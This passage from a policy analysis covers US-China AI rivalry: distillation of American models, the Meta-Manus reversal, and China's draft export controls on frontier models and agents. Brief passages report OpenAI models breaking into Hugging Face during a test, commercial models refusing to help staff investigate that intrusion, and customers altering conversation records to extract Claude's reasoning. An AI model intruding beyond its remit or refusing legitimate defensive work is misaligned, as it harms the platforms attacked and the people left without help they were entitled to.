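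The companies have done more themselves. By early April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports. On 31 August Anthropic began stopping API customers from altering the record of a conversation, which some had done to extract Claude's reasoning. It applied this first to new accounts, where it saw the most abuse, and then to every account using its newest Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic estimates that its measures together cut the reasoning a distiller could extract by 90 to 99%, Zhou Zhou reports. The measures also cost it revenue and risked disrupting legitimate customers. David Sacks suggested that such defences made government action less urgent.

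### Beijing's answer

Chinese officials defend distillation and mostly avoid discussing specific cases. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, officials from the US Commerce Department warned Chinese regulators that collecting US models' outputs for distillation could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials called distillation a standard method and said they were open to acting against real theft, but made no specific promises. The same month, The Straits Times reported that Beijing was discussing tougher penalties for stealing AI technology from China.

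After the September advisory, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of smears and attributed China's progress to self-reliance. Stan (2026) notes in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that Mao did not address the allegations about particular companies, and knew of no detailed rebuttal from the companies themselves. Alibaba and Moonshot did not respond to reporters who asked about the earlier accusations. Their silence is only weak evidence of guilt, because a detailed denial would invite questions about their training data whether or not they had copied anything.

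The accused companies have one good argument, which is that American laboratories trained their own models largely on other people's writing, taken from the internet mostly without asking or paying. Johnson notes that several lawsuits have been filed over this. The laboratories' conduct doesn't excuse opening accounts under false names, but it makes it harder for the American companies to argue that nobody may learn from their models' output without permission.

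### How much copying explains

A US official told Reuters in November that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed. Both sides have an interest in the explanation they gave, so the volumes and dates of the distillation are a better guide.

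The volumes look tiny compared with a large model's training data. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report. If each of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to the company contained 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, they would total 300 million tokens, or about one fifty-thousandth of V3's training data. On the same assumption, even Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges would equal less than half a percent of it.

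But this comparison understates their importance. Developers first train a model on vast amounts of ordinary text, then on a much smaller set of good examples that teach it to reason, follow instructions and write working code. DeepSeek's paper on R1, the reasoning model that made it famous in January 2025, describes a late stage of training on about 800,000 examples. In a set that size, 150,000 good answers from Claude could matter a lot, and MiniMax's 13 million would be more than enough for an entire training stage like this.

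Some of the progress clearly came from the companies' own work. DeepSeek trained R1 largely by having it attempt mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, which doesn't require another model's output. Moonshot has published a method for keeping very large training runs stable. A customer can't get this kind of engineering by asking Claude questions, and other laboratories have since used the published work.

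The dates also cast doubt on the official account. The September advisory lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. At least eight of them came out after R1, and one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out at the end of September 2025. DeepSeek kept updating both models, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but in that case the list is little evidence of how DeepSeek built the original ones. The agencies also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure was never a full budget, and DeepSeek's own report excludes earlier research and experiments from it.

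The case against Kimi K3 has a similar limit. Fable 5 was available for three days in June before the US order took it offline, and it returned on 1 July. K3 was already out when Kratsios made his accusation on 22 July, so Moonshot had less than four weeks to collect Fable's answers and use them. That is long enough to improve the final stage of training, but not to train the base of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which takes months.

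Chinese models still trail the best American ones. Moonshot itself ranks K3 behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium said on the Trivium China Podcast in July that Chinese models were "relatively far behind" the leading edge. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026, before K3, that they had lagged by about seven months on average since 2023. A steady lag fits the copying theory, since a model trained on another's outputs rarely surpasses it, but a laboratory doing its own research with fewer chips would also lag.

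On this evidence, distillation has probably saved Chinese companies months of work on particular skills, above all programming, but has not been the main source of their progress. The agencies may have better evidence that they haven't published. Anthropic's new defences offer a fairer test. If Chinese development depends mainly on copying, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen over the next year, at least if other American companies also block distillation.

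### Chinese models in American products

Meanwhile, prominent US developers are selling products based on Chinese open-weight models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). Schaefer attributes this to ordinary supply and demand. Many businesses want cheap AI that they can run and modify themselves, and in July very few competitive American models of that kind existed.

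They also want tools that won't refuse to help in an emergency. During a test in July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Schaefer, the platform's staff first tried to investigate with leading commercial models, but those models' safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker, so the staff used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead.

The first American limits covered government devices. In early 2025 the US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek, and Texas, New York and Virginia barred it from state-owned devices. They feared that the Chinese state would obtain users' data. This is a sound reason to avoid DeepSeek's app, which sends conversations to servers in China, but it doesn't apply to an open-weight model that a company runs on its own computers. Such a model could still contain hidden flaws or write insecure code.

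In April two House committees began investigating American products that use Chinese models, arguing that these products spread capabilities stolen from American models to hundreds of thousands of programmers. On 1 October Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI models from "foreign entities of concern" and require them to remove any they already have. It would also cover software built on such models, so an American company that used one could lose its federal customers. The bill exempts law enforcement, national security and security research.

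The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill has a similar ban for the Pentagon. According to Zhou Zhou, it names ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and extends to models substantially derived from theirs, even through distillation. The ban would therefore cover an American model trained on the answers of these Chinese models, which Washington itself describes as copies of American ones. It was not yet law in October, when the House had passed its own version of the bill and the Senate's was still at the committee stage (Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

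Private companies can still use Chinese models. Cooper (2026), in *CNBC*, reported in July that the government wanted to restrict private use too, because businesses were adopting the models to cut costs. A ban would raise those costs and hurt small companies most. A ban would be easier to defend if American substitutes were good enough. Reflection AI, an American start-up backed by Nvidia, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October, but one release doesn't establish that customers can switch without losing quality or paying more.

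### American tools in China

Beijing has had less need to ban American chatbots, because the main companies don't offer them in China. Since 2023 it has required many public AI services to register with the authorities. Its recent warnings concern tools installed on users' own computers. In March 2026 government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices against installing OpenClaw, an AI agent that can operate a computer for its user (Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026)). The notices are poor evidence of a campaign against American AI, because they cited security and OpenClaw was created by an Austrian programmer.

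Programmers in China used Claude Code widely despite Anthropic's ban. In the summer of 2026, users learned that it contained hidden code that could identify people in China or linked to Chinese laboratories. An Anthropic employee described this as an experiment from March to stop account abuse. Reuters reported that on 8 July a vulnerability database run by China's industry ministry called the code a "backdoor" that could send a user's location and identity markers abroad without consent. It advised people to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to a newer one. Since upgrading was an option, the ministry was probably not trying to force Claude Code out of the country.

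Alibaba was stricter. The Standard's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool* reports that the company told staff to stop using Claude Code at work and switch to its own product, Qoder. Anthropic had accused Alibaba of copying Claude the month before, which gave the company its own reasons to keep employees off a tool that could report who they were.

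## China's limits on AI founders, staff and foreign money

In 2026 China also moved to stop American companies from acquiring its AI companies and their engineers. On 27 April it ordered Meta to give up Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta had bought Manus four months earlier for about $2 billion. China then placed new limits on investment abroad. Reports of travel restrictions also followed, but the government has never published any such restrictions.

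### How Manus left China

Manus is an AI agent that plans and completes tasks for a user, with tools such as a web browser. An analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, published by the legal directory Chambers, cites a Wall Street Journal report that engineers at Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company set up in April 2022, built the early version. A Singapore company also named Butterfly Effect followed around 2023. After Manus came out in March 2025, the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment and took a board seat.

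In mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. It closed its offices in China and laid off staff there. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) says the move let it avoid American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI. By December it had 105 employees and reported annual recurring revenue of over $100 million. On 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta. Neither company disclosed the price, which the press put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

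Ten days later, on 8 January, China's Ministry of Commerce said it would assess whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on export control, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfers and cross-border mergers. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, opened a security review the same month, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had questioned two Manus executives and advised them not to leave the country, which it described as guidance, not a formal exit ban. The commerce ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter, but another agency could have given the advice.

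The NDRC's one-line order of 27 April prohibited the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project" and required the parties to withdraw from the deal. It gave no reasons and, as Chan, Leung and Chan (2026) noted in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, didn't name Meta. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls the order the first publicly confirmed use of China's investment review to undo a cross-border AI deal.

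### The legal grounds

China's Foreign Investment Law covers investment that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly", so it could apply to Meta's purchase of Manus even though, on paper, an American company had bought a Singaporean one. Under measures in force since January 2021, officials can review purchases that give a foreigner control of a business in fields such as key technologies and important internet services. Control can mean owning over half the shares or having a material influence on the business's decisions, staff, finances or technology, according to Kenneth Zhou's *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026).

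Officials could therefore treat the purchase of the Singapore company as an indirect purchase of something built in Beijing. The Chambers analysis suggests that they wrote "project" instead of "company" because they viewed the technology, the team and the move abroad as one continuous matter. This reasoning is inferred, because the order contains no explanation.

The investment review is the only legal ground the government is known to have applied. The Ministry of Commerce listed other laws in January but never announced a breach of any of them. Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, thinks export control was a serious concern because Manus's engineers had developed its algorithms largely in China. But the closest entry in the technology export catalogue covers speech technology and AI interfaces designed for Chinese and minority languages, and there is no public evidence that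 Manus's product fell within it. The investment review was easier to use because officials didn't have to show that any listed technology had left the country.

The companies could not appeal the order because the law makes review decisions final, but they may have had chances to prevent it. A full review has three stages totaling 105 working days, and officials can extend the last stage in special circumstances. During the review, officials ask questions, and the parties can change the deal or accept conditions. Chambers infers that talks of this kind failed before the order was issued, which is plausible, though neither side has said so.

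### Undoing a completed purchase

The 2021 measures require the parties to a prohibited deal to dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the situation that existed before the investment. China has no direct power over the share register of a Singapore company, but Manus and Meta both had reasons to comply. China had power over Manus's Chinese executives whenever they were in the country, and Meta earns a lot from Chinese companies that advertise abroad.

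By 12 June Meta had cut all operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). A week later, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) relayed a report that early investors planned to buy the company back for $2 billion. DoNews' *消息称腾讯牵头回购Manus* summarises a Financial Times report that the Chinese internet company Tencent would become the largest shareholder without taking control, and that Benchmark had chosen to leave.

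Manus announced on 11 August that it would become independent again. A person close to the company told Caixin that three earlier investors, Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, had bought the shares back from Meta for $2 billion (*Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus*, 2026). Manus also said it would delete data that some users had created since the day of the Meta deal, and gave them about twelve days to back it up.

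If these figures are right, Meta recovered at least 80% of what it had paid. But the order did not return Manus to what it was before the deal, because its main American investor had gone. It also could not remove what Meta had learned, since Meta had begun building Manus's technology into its own chatbots and its engineers had several months to study how the agent worked. Outsiders can't check whether they kept any code. The order's clearest effect was to stop Meta from owning whatever the team builds next.

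On 8 October, Manus's parent announced that it had raised over $500 million from investors led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital (AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026)). The reported valuation was $4 billion (Deutscher's *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (2026)), twice the price of the buyback.

It is less clear whether Manus is still a Singapore company. In June it was considering a joint venture incorporated in China, but the Financial Times reported in July that it would stay in Singapore. *Manus完成新一轮融资 博裕投资、IDG资本领投* (可杨, 2026), a report on the October announcement, then named the Beijing company as Manus's parent. If that is accurate, Manus's ownership has moved back to China along with most of its funding.

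### New rules and unpublished restrictions

The firmest of the measures around the Manus case is a regulation on outbound investment that Premier Li Qiang signed and that took effect on 1 July (Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on outbound investment* (2026)). It is published law, with 34 articles, and applies to every industry. Article 13, translated in Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*, bars investors from getting around export bans by posting engineers abroad, training people there or giving technical help remotely. For technologies that are restricted rather than prohibited, investors need permission to do any of these things. Violators can lose the right to invest abroad for up to three years, according to Zhong Lun's *从「出海经营」到「全球治理」* (2026), a guide by a Chinese law firm.

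The regulation also sets up a security review for investments abroad and for later sales of the assets. It covers individuals living in China as well as companies, although the detailed rules for individuals had not yet been issued. A founder who sets up a Singapore company and moves a product there could now face a review at that stage. With Manus, officials intervened only after the company had moved and been sold.

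China has not published a text setting out the travel limits. On 26 May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that some staff doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. Reuters couldn't immediately verify this (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*). The report is believable because China has long placed similar limits on sensitive researchers and executives of state-owned companies, and the Manus executives reportedly received similar travel advice in March. But it doesn't establish how many people need permission or how often officials refuse it.

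Three anonymous people told Reuters in July that China was investigating whether several AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export-control laws. The report, carried by The Straits Times, named only one of the start-ups, Manus.

Only one of those people mentioned restricting who may fund AI start-ups, saying officials had raised it in the Ministry of Commerce's talks with AI companies, so it is best treated as a rumour about a possible policy. The NDRC had reportedly said in April that it would look much more closely at foreign, and especially American, investment in Chinese AI companies. China's securities regulator was also becoming stricter with businesses that list their shares through foreign holding companies, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026).

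The best-known laboratories could probably manage without foreign investors. DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) this year, including 30 billion from large institutions such as the Chinese government, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). A limit on foreign money would hurt young companies more. Manus, for example, took money from an American fund within about two months of releasing its product.

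### American limits on money and work

Since January 2025, a US Treasury Department rule has limited what Americans may invest in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum technology and certain AI systems. It bans investment in AI built for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, and in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. For many smaller models, investors only have to notify the Treasury. Congress wrote similar limits into the annual defence act in December 2025.

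Both governments therefore try to stop American money from reaching Chinese AI. The US government fears that American investors will strengthen China, while the Chinese government fears that they will take control of Chinese companies. The American rule is more predictable because it has published thresholds, so an investor can usually work out in advance whether a deal is legal.

The United States and China also use different tests for whether a company is Chinese. The Treasury looks mainly at where a company is incorporated, where it has its headquarters and main business, and whether Chinese persons own at least half of it. A start-up can change all of these by moving and selling shares. Chinese officials seem to have looked at where Manus's engineers built the product, which a later move can't change. A company can therefore stop counting as Chinese under the Treasury's investment rules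 while the NDRC still treats it as Chinese.

US limits on people are narrower than those China has reportedly imposed. Since October 2022, US citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to help develop or make advanced chips at certain plants in China. BIS warned in May 2025 that they may also need one to help train AI models for foreign military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The United States does not require its AI researchers to get permission to travel, and no general rule stops an American from working on an ordinary commercial language model at Alibaba, provided they take no controlled technology with them.

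The two countries are more alike on forced sales. The US government spent years trying to make ByteDance give up TikTok's American business, and in January 2026 a new joint venture took it over, with ByteDance keeping 19.9%. As Chambers points out, ByteDance could read the government's reasons and challenge the law up to the Supreme Court, where it lost, while Meta had no such opportunity in China.

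### What the dates suggest about motive

The Ministry of Commerce announced its assessment in the Manus case three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so fear of Mythos can't explain why the case began. Work on the outbound-investment regulation started even earlier. The Chinese government put it in its 2025 legislative plan, and officials spent more than a year drafting it. The State Council, China's cabinet, approved it on 17 April (Reed Smith (2026)), only ten days after the Mythos announcement. Mythos may have hardened attitudes before the order of 27 April or the travel limits reported in May, but no official has linked either to Mythos.

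Beijing's worry about losing talent and technology fits the timing much better. The ministry reacted within ten days of the Meta announcement, and the later measures also address people and know-how leaving the country. The Chambers analysis, which is broadly sympathetic to the decision, calls it protection for China's AI industry and a warning to founders who build a product in China and then sell it to a large American company. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, said the order was not a ban on AI companies going abroad. Manus's history supports this so far, since the company released a new version for foreign users shortly before its October fundraising.

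The order came 109 calendar days after the ministry's announcement, within the time that the review rules allow, so its date can be explained without politics. Some suspected a bargaining move because the order also came weeks before President Trump met Xi Jinping in May. Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) noted the timing. But if Beijing had wanted something to trade, it would probably have softened the order at or after the summit. Instead, Meta had finished separating its systems from Manus's by June.

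Earlier American controls probably mattered too, but less directly. The Treasury rule gave Chinese founders who wanted American money a reason to move their companies abroad, and Manus's move was part of what alarmed Beijing. Kenneth Zhou says Chinese start-ups also set up offshore companies to raise money worldwide and to avoid China's own rules on data and technology exports. The new regulation makes those rules harder to avoid, regardless of US investment policy.

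## China's draft export controls on frontier models

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding general-purpose AI models to the country's list of restricted technologies. China's new rules on outbound investment stop companies from moving technologies on that list abroad by posting engineers there. Under the draft, a Chinese company would also need a licence to hand one of its largest or most capable models to a foreigner, though foreigners could still use the model over the internet. Companies could keep publishing weights under a licence that officials promise to grant more or less automatically.

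### Why Beijing likes open weights

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, and the government has encouraged this. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) traces the policy mainly to a shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States, which put it about two years behind. In 2025 the four biggest American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI, while their Chinese rivals invested less than $40 billion.

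Publishing weights makes up for some of this. Developers elsewhere improve the model at their own expense, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to run it well. The chipmakers need the help, since by Liang's estimate it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

Open models also serve Chinese diplomacy. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is meant to narrow the gap in AI between rich and poor countries. Xi Jinping set out China's promises to them in a speech there. According to Cheung and Wang, China mainly offers members access to models. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor they cite, expects countries that adopt Chinese open models to accept Chinese technical standards too.

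Chinese companies are less united on whether to publish their models' weights. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), said in 2025 that a Chinese company had to publish its weights to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". But ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sells its Qwen 3 Max model only through an API. In January 2026 Chinese media described an argument inside Alibaba between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who cared more about API revenue. A limit on publishing weights would therefore hurt Z.ai much more than ByteDance.

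In May, at a discussion organised by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised the objection that nobody can take back open weights. But Gu also called them "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty", which is closer to the idea of strategic infrastructure than most official language in either country. A Chinese bank or army unit that holds a model's weights can run it offline on secret data, and no supplier can switch it off. A closed Chinese model would keep the data in China, but its owner could still cut off the service.

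A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of today's largest models makes little difference to China's security. The engineer argued that few people have the computing power to run them on a threatening scale, and that the United States, which has that power, already has better models. This is a fair argument about American intelligence agencies, but it is weaker for criminals, who can rent enough chips to run one copy of a large model. One copy may be enough to find a flaw in a hospital's software.

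### From a scholar's proposal to talks with companies

At the same discussion in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed sorting open-source AI into three tiers. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file a notice with regulators. Strategic and frontier technology would face a security assessment and export controls. Core technology that affects national security would in principle remain unpublished, or be published only in a limited way under strict control.

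Other scholars called for similar restrictions. Huang Li, working on a state-funded research project, proposed a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would include any model that could help someone make parts of a chemical or biological weapon, or whose weights would help an attacker find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the last condition would cover most good programming models, since they can all find some flaws.

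On 7 July Reuters reported that MOFCOM had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on their most advanced models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a later Reuters report, says the talks covered restricting foreign access even to models not yet released. Cheung and Wang add that officials raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. Analysts at Trivium China thought the talks could change how Chinese companies release weights, and that Beijing was weighing its models' competitiveness against the security risk.

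The talks did not immediately stop anyone from publishing model weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and put its full weights online on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model.

A draft already existed by then, or nearly did. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, says that officials began preparing it in the first half of 2026 and consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies, so the July talks were probably part of that consultation. No direct evidence shows that Chen's proposal influenced the draft. The two are structured similarly, but the catalogue had divided technologies into free, restricted and prohibited long before Chen spoke.

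### Announcement No. 48

The two ministries published the draft as Announcement No. 48 (2026). It would add 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. It would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. Anyone could comment until 15 November on the choice of technologies, the technical thresholds, the policy on each technology and the exceptions.

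One requirement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register on a MOFCOM website before exporting any of the 40 technologies or completing exports already under way. They must register when they transfer ownership of a technology to someone abroad, license it for use abroad, or transfer control of its owner to a foreigner. The last condition would cover another sale like Meta's purchase of Manus. MOFCOM can also require registration in other cases.

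Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They then tell MOFCOM who is sending and receiving it, the destination, the intended use and the expected price. The ministries say they want to learn how much demand there is for such exports and guard against risks before the final rules exist. Exporters must register but don't need approval, though registering a sensitive deal gives officials a chance to object.

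This temporary duty lasts until the ministries formally revise the catalogue and the new version takes effect. It has no fixed end date and did not lapse when comments closed on 15 November.

The companies' objections are known only through Yuyuan Tantian, a state-run commentary account. Two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng, who took part in the consultation, told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries had kept adjusting the AI entries since a first draft some months earlier, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. They didn't say what those concerns were. By then, according to Yuyuan Tantian, the companies cared more about whether clearer compliance instructions would follow. The lawyers' claim is plausible because the published draft is much milder than what officials reportedly discussed in July, but a state-run account has an incentive to describe the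 consultation as a success.

### What the AI entries cover

Two of the AI entries concern training data. They would ban the export of models trained on China's "core data" and require a licence to export models trained on "important data". Chinese data law defines core data as information that bears on national security, key parts of the economy or major public interests, and important data as a less sensitive class. Yuyuan Tantian says the two entries apply to models of any size. They are presumably aimed at models that ministries, banks or power companies train on their own records, since an ordinary chatbot is trained mostly on public text.

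Other entries concern AI agents, and the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang has published their thresholds. An agent would need a licence if it could, for example, break a job into at least 20 successive steps and complete 90% of them, or choose correctly among 200 outside tools 90% of the time. A system that coordinates 60 or more agents at once could also need one. Companies could not export such an agent at all if they built it specifically or mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure.

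By late 2026 these standards are not demanding for a commercial agent. Nanfengchuang expects that Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai could need a licence to transfer their agents abroad or install them there. Separate conditions cover systems that control at least ten units, decide within a fifth of a second and beat 90% of people at standard strategy games. The magazine reads this as a military category, but notes that it could also cover the software behind the best computer opponents in Chinese video games.

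The draft's cyber entries would bar companies from exporting technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, but would let them export AI-assisted technology for finding software vulnerabilities if they have a licence. MOFCOM's spokesperson said that criminals or other hostile groups could use the malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure, defence systems and core government networks. The catalogue has restricted methods for both finding flaws and writing malicious code since 2020, so the draft's main change here is to move AI-based methods for writing malicious code from restricted to prohibited. The stricter treatment is sensible because defenders need to find flaws in order to repair them, but have much less use for malware that rewrites itself to avoid detection.

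These entries are less clear about a general model that happens to be good at hacking, as Mythos Preview was. If a Chinese laboratory trained a similar model, officials could treat it as an ordinary large model, which would need a licence, or as technology for generating malicious code, which nobody may export. MOFCOM doesn't specify which in its published answers. This ambiguity may matter more than any numerical threshold, because it was a model of this kind that first alarmed both governments.

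The hardware entries cover the design of AI processors, flash memory and working memory, and the methods for making thousands of chips work together. The draft covers chip designs for manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres or finer, a level that leading chipmakers reached in the mid-2010s. Nanfengchuang calls this a fairly low bar that would cover much of the Chinese industry, including Huawei's chip designers. Companies could still sell finished chips abroad, because the catalogue controls knowledge, not products made with it. The threshold for computing clusters is 10,000 AI chips. A Chinese company would need a licence to supply a customer in the Gulf with a complete data centre of that size and the software to run it.

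### Three tests for large models

A large model's core technology would need a licence if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the ten most capable in the world. The training threshold is the same as in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule and bears just as little relation to how Chinese laboratories work.

Engineers estimate training compute with a simple formula:

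compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to predict each token. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations for each one. The distinction between active and total parameters matters because most large Chinese models consist of many specialised parts and use only a few of them for each token. The other parts make the model larger but add little to the computation needed to train it.

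Moonshot reports that Kimi K2, its main model of 2025, has one trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training it took an estimated 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12), or about 3 × 10^24 operations, which is 3% of the limit. The model also has half the parameters needed to meet the size condition, so only its ranking could bring it under the controls.

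A model with three times as many active parameters, trained on twice as many tokens, would still reach only an estimated 18% of the compute limit. To reach 10^26 on 15.5 trillion tokens, a developer would need more than a trillion active parameters. The formula leaves out later stages of training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and these can use a lot of compute. But for companies short of chips, the compute condition will probably matter little for some time.

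The parameter count matters more. According to Nanfengchuang, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 each have more than two trillion parameters. Officials can check the number easily, but it's a poor guide to ability. A developer can add rarely active parameters without making the model much better, or stop at 1.9 trillion to avoid the rule. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and, by the magazine's account, ranks in the world's top ten.

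The ranking condition would catch such models and comes closest to what the government cares about, but it is also the hardest to apply. Nanfengchuang's account of the entry names no leaderboard, and leaderboards rank models differently, since a model can be the best at designing web pages and mediocre at mathematics. A developer can't be sure of a model's rank before releasing it, and the rank changes whenever a competitor releases something better. If American companies fill the top ten with several versions of the same models, a strong Chinese model could fall outside the controls without getting any weaker. The compute and parameter limits do spare companies from guessing what regulators want, as Yuyuan Tantian says in praising the draft's objective figures, but the ranking condition does not.

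### Why use over the internet is exempt

MOFCOM's spokesperson said each case depends on whether restricted technology leaves China. The draft doesn't treat access through an API, an app or a website as exporting the model, because the weights can stay in China. It treats online software built on a restricted model the same way.

The exemption also protects Chinese companies' main way of earning money abroad. AsiaOne notes that it could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding overseas while Beijing scrutinizes more sensitive transfers. Foreigners can still use Chinese models for hacking or distillation under the exemption. Beijing accepts those risks, perhaps because it can order a Chinese company to close accounts at any time.

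| How a model reaches foreign users | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | not an export of the model |
| reduced version running on the user's own device | not an export of the model |
| weights already published | outside the controls |
| new open-source release | automatic licence |
| installed abroad in the company's own cloud | may get an automatic licence |
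| restricted model otherwise installed abroad | ordinary licence |
| model trained on core data | prohibited |

The exemption for devices doesn't fit the spokesperson's explanation very well. If a model runs on a phone in Brazil, its weights have left China. The exemption probably exists because a version small enough for a phone is much weaker than the original, and because requiring a licence for every foreign phone or car with a Chinese assistant would be unworkable.

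Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* explains that a company could qualify for the easier procedure if it used its own cloud. The company would then keep control of the weights. By contrast, if a foreign bank wanted to run ERNIE 5.0 on its own servers, Baidu would have to hand over weights that it has not published and could not easily get back.

The same easier procedure applies to designs that Chinese chip companies send abroad for manufacture. This concession matters because China's own factories can't make enough advanced chips, and a strict rule would have cut its designers off from foreign factories.

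### Does a first release count as an export?

The draft exempts technology already in the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers, so anyone may continue to copy Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights are published. It is less clear how the draft applies when a company wants to publish a new model. One could argue that publishing the weights puts them in the public domain, so no controlled export takes place, or that the weights are still secret, and therefore still controlled, when the company uploads them.

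MOFCOM's answers clearly support the second reading. The spokesperson listed open-sourcing AI technology among the exports that would receive automatic licences, which implies that open-sourcing counts as an export. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) makes the same distinction between past releases, which are outside the controls, and future ones, which can get automatic licences.

By 23 October, a week after the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then gone ahead with open-source releases and foreign licensing, according to Yuyuan Tantian, an account close to the state. It did not name the models or say how long registration took. The two cases are encouraging for other companies, but they don't show how officials would handle a model they were worried about.

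The main uncertainty is how automatic the licence would be. MOFCOM promises that companies could "basically" export as soon as they report, which leaves some room for discretion. If officials must grant every such licence, the rule only gives them advance notice of a release, but if they can delay one while they ask questions, they have a veto over open-weight frontier models. The registration form does little to clarify this, because its fields cover the recipient, country and price, and a free download has no price and no particular recipient.

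This easier treatment probably doesn't cover prohibited technology. Liu Hongmei, one of the Dacheng lawyers, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies may not export prohibited technology at all, whereas they can apply for permission to export restricted technology. A company therefore could not publish a model trained on core data. If officials decided that a model with Mythos's skills was technology for generating malicious code, they could stop its release without changing the general policy on open source.

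Except in such cases, the draft is less strict than the scholars' plans. Chen wanted frontier models to pass a security assessment before publication, and Huang wanted to ban the release of some altogether. The ministries would apply their ordinary licensing to private transfers of weights but require only a much easier licence to release the same weights publicly. This makes more sense as industrial policy than as security policy, since a private sale to one foreign company spreads a model far less than a public download does. A public release brings Chinese companies users, outside improvements and influence over technical standards, while a private sale can give one foreign competitor an exclusive advantage.

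### "Not aimed at any country"

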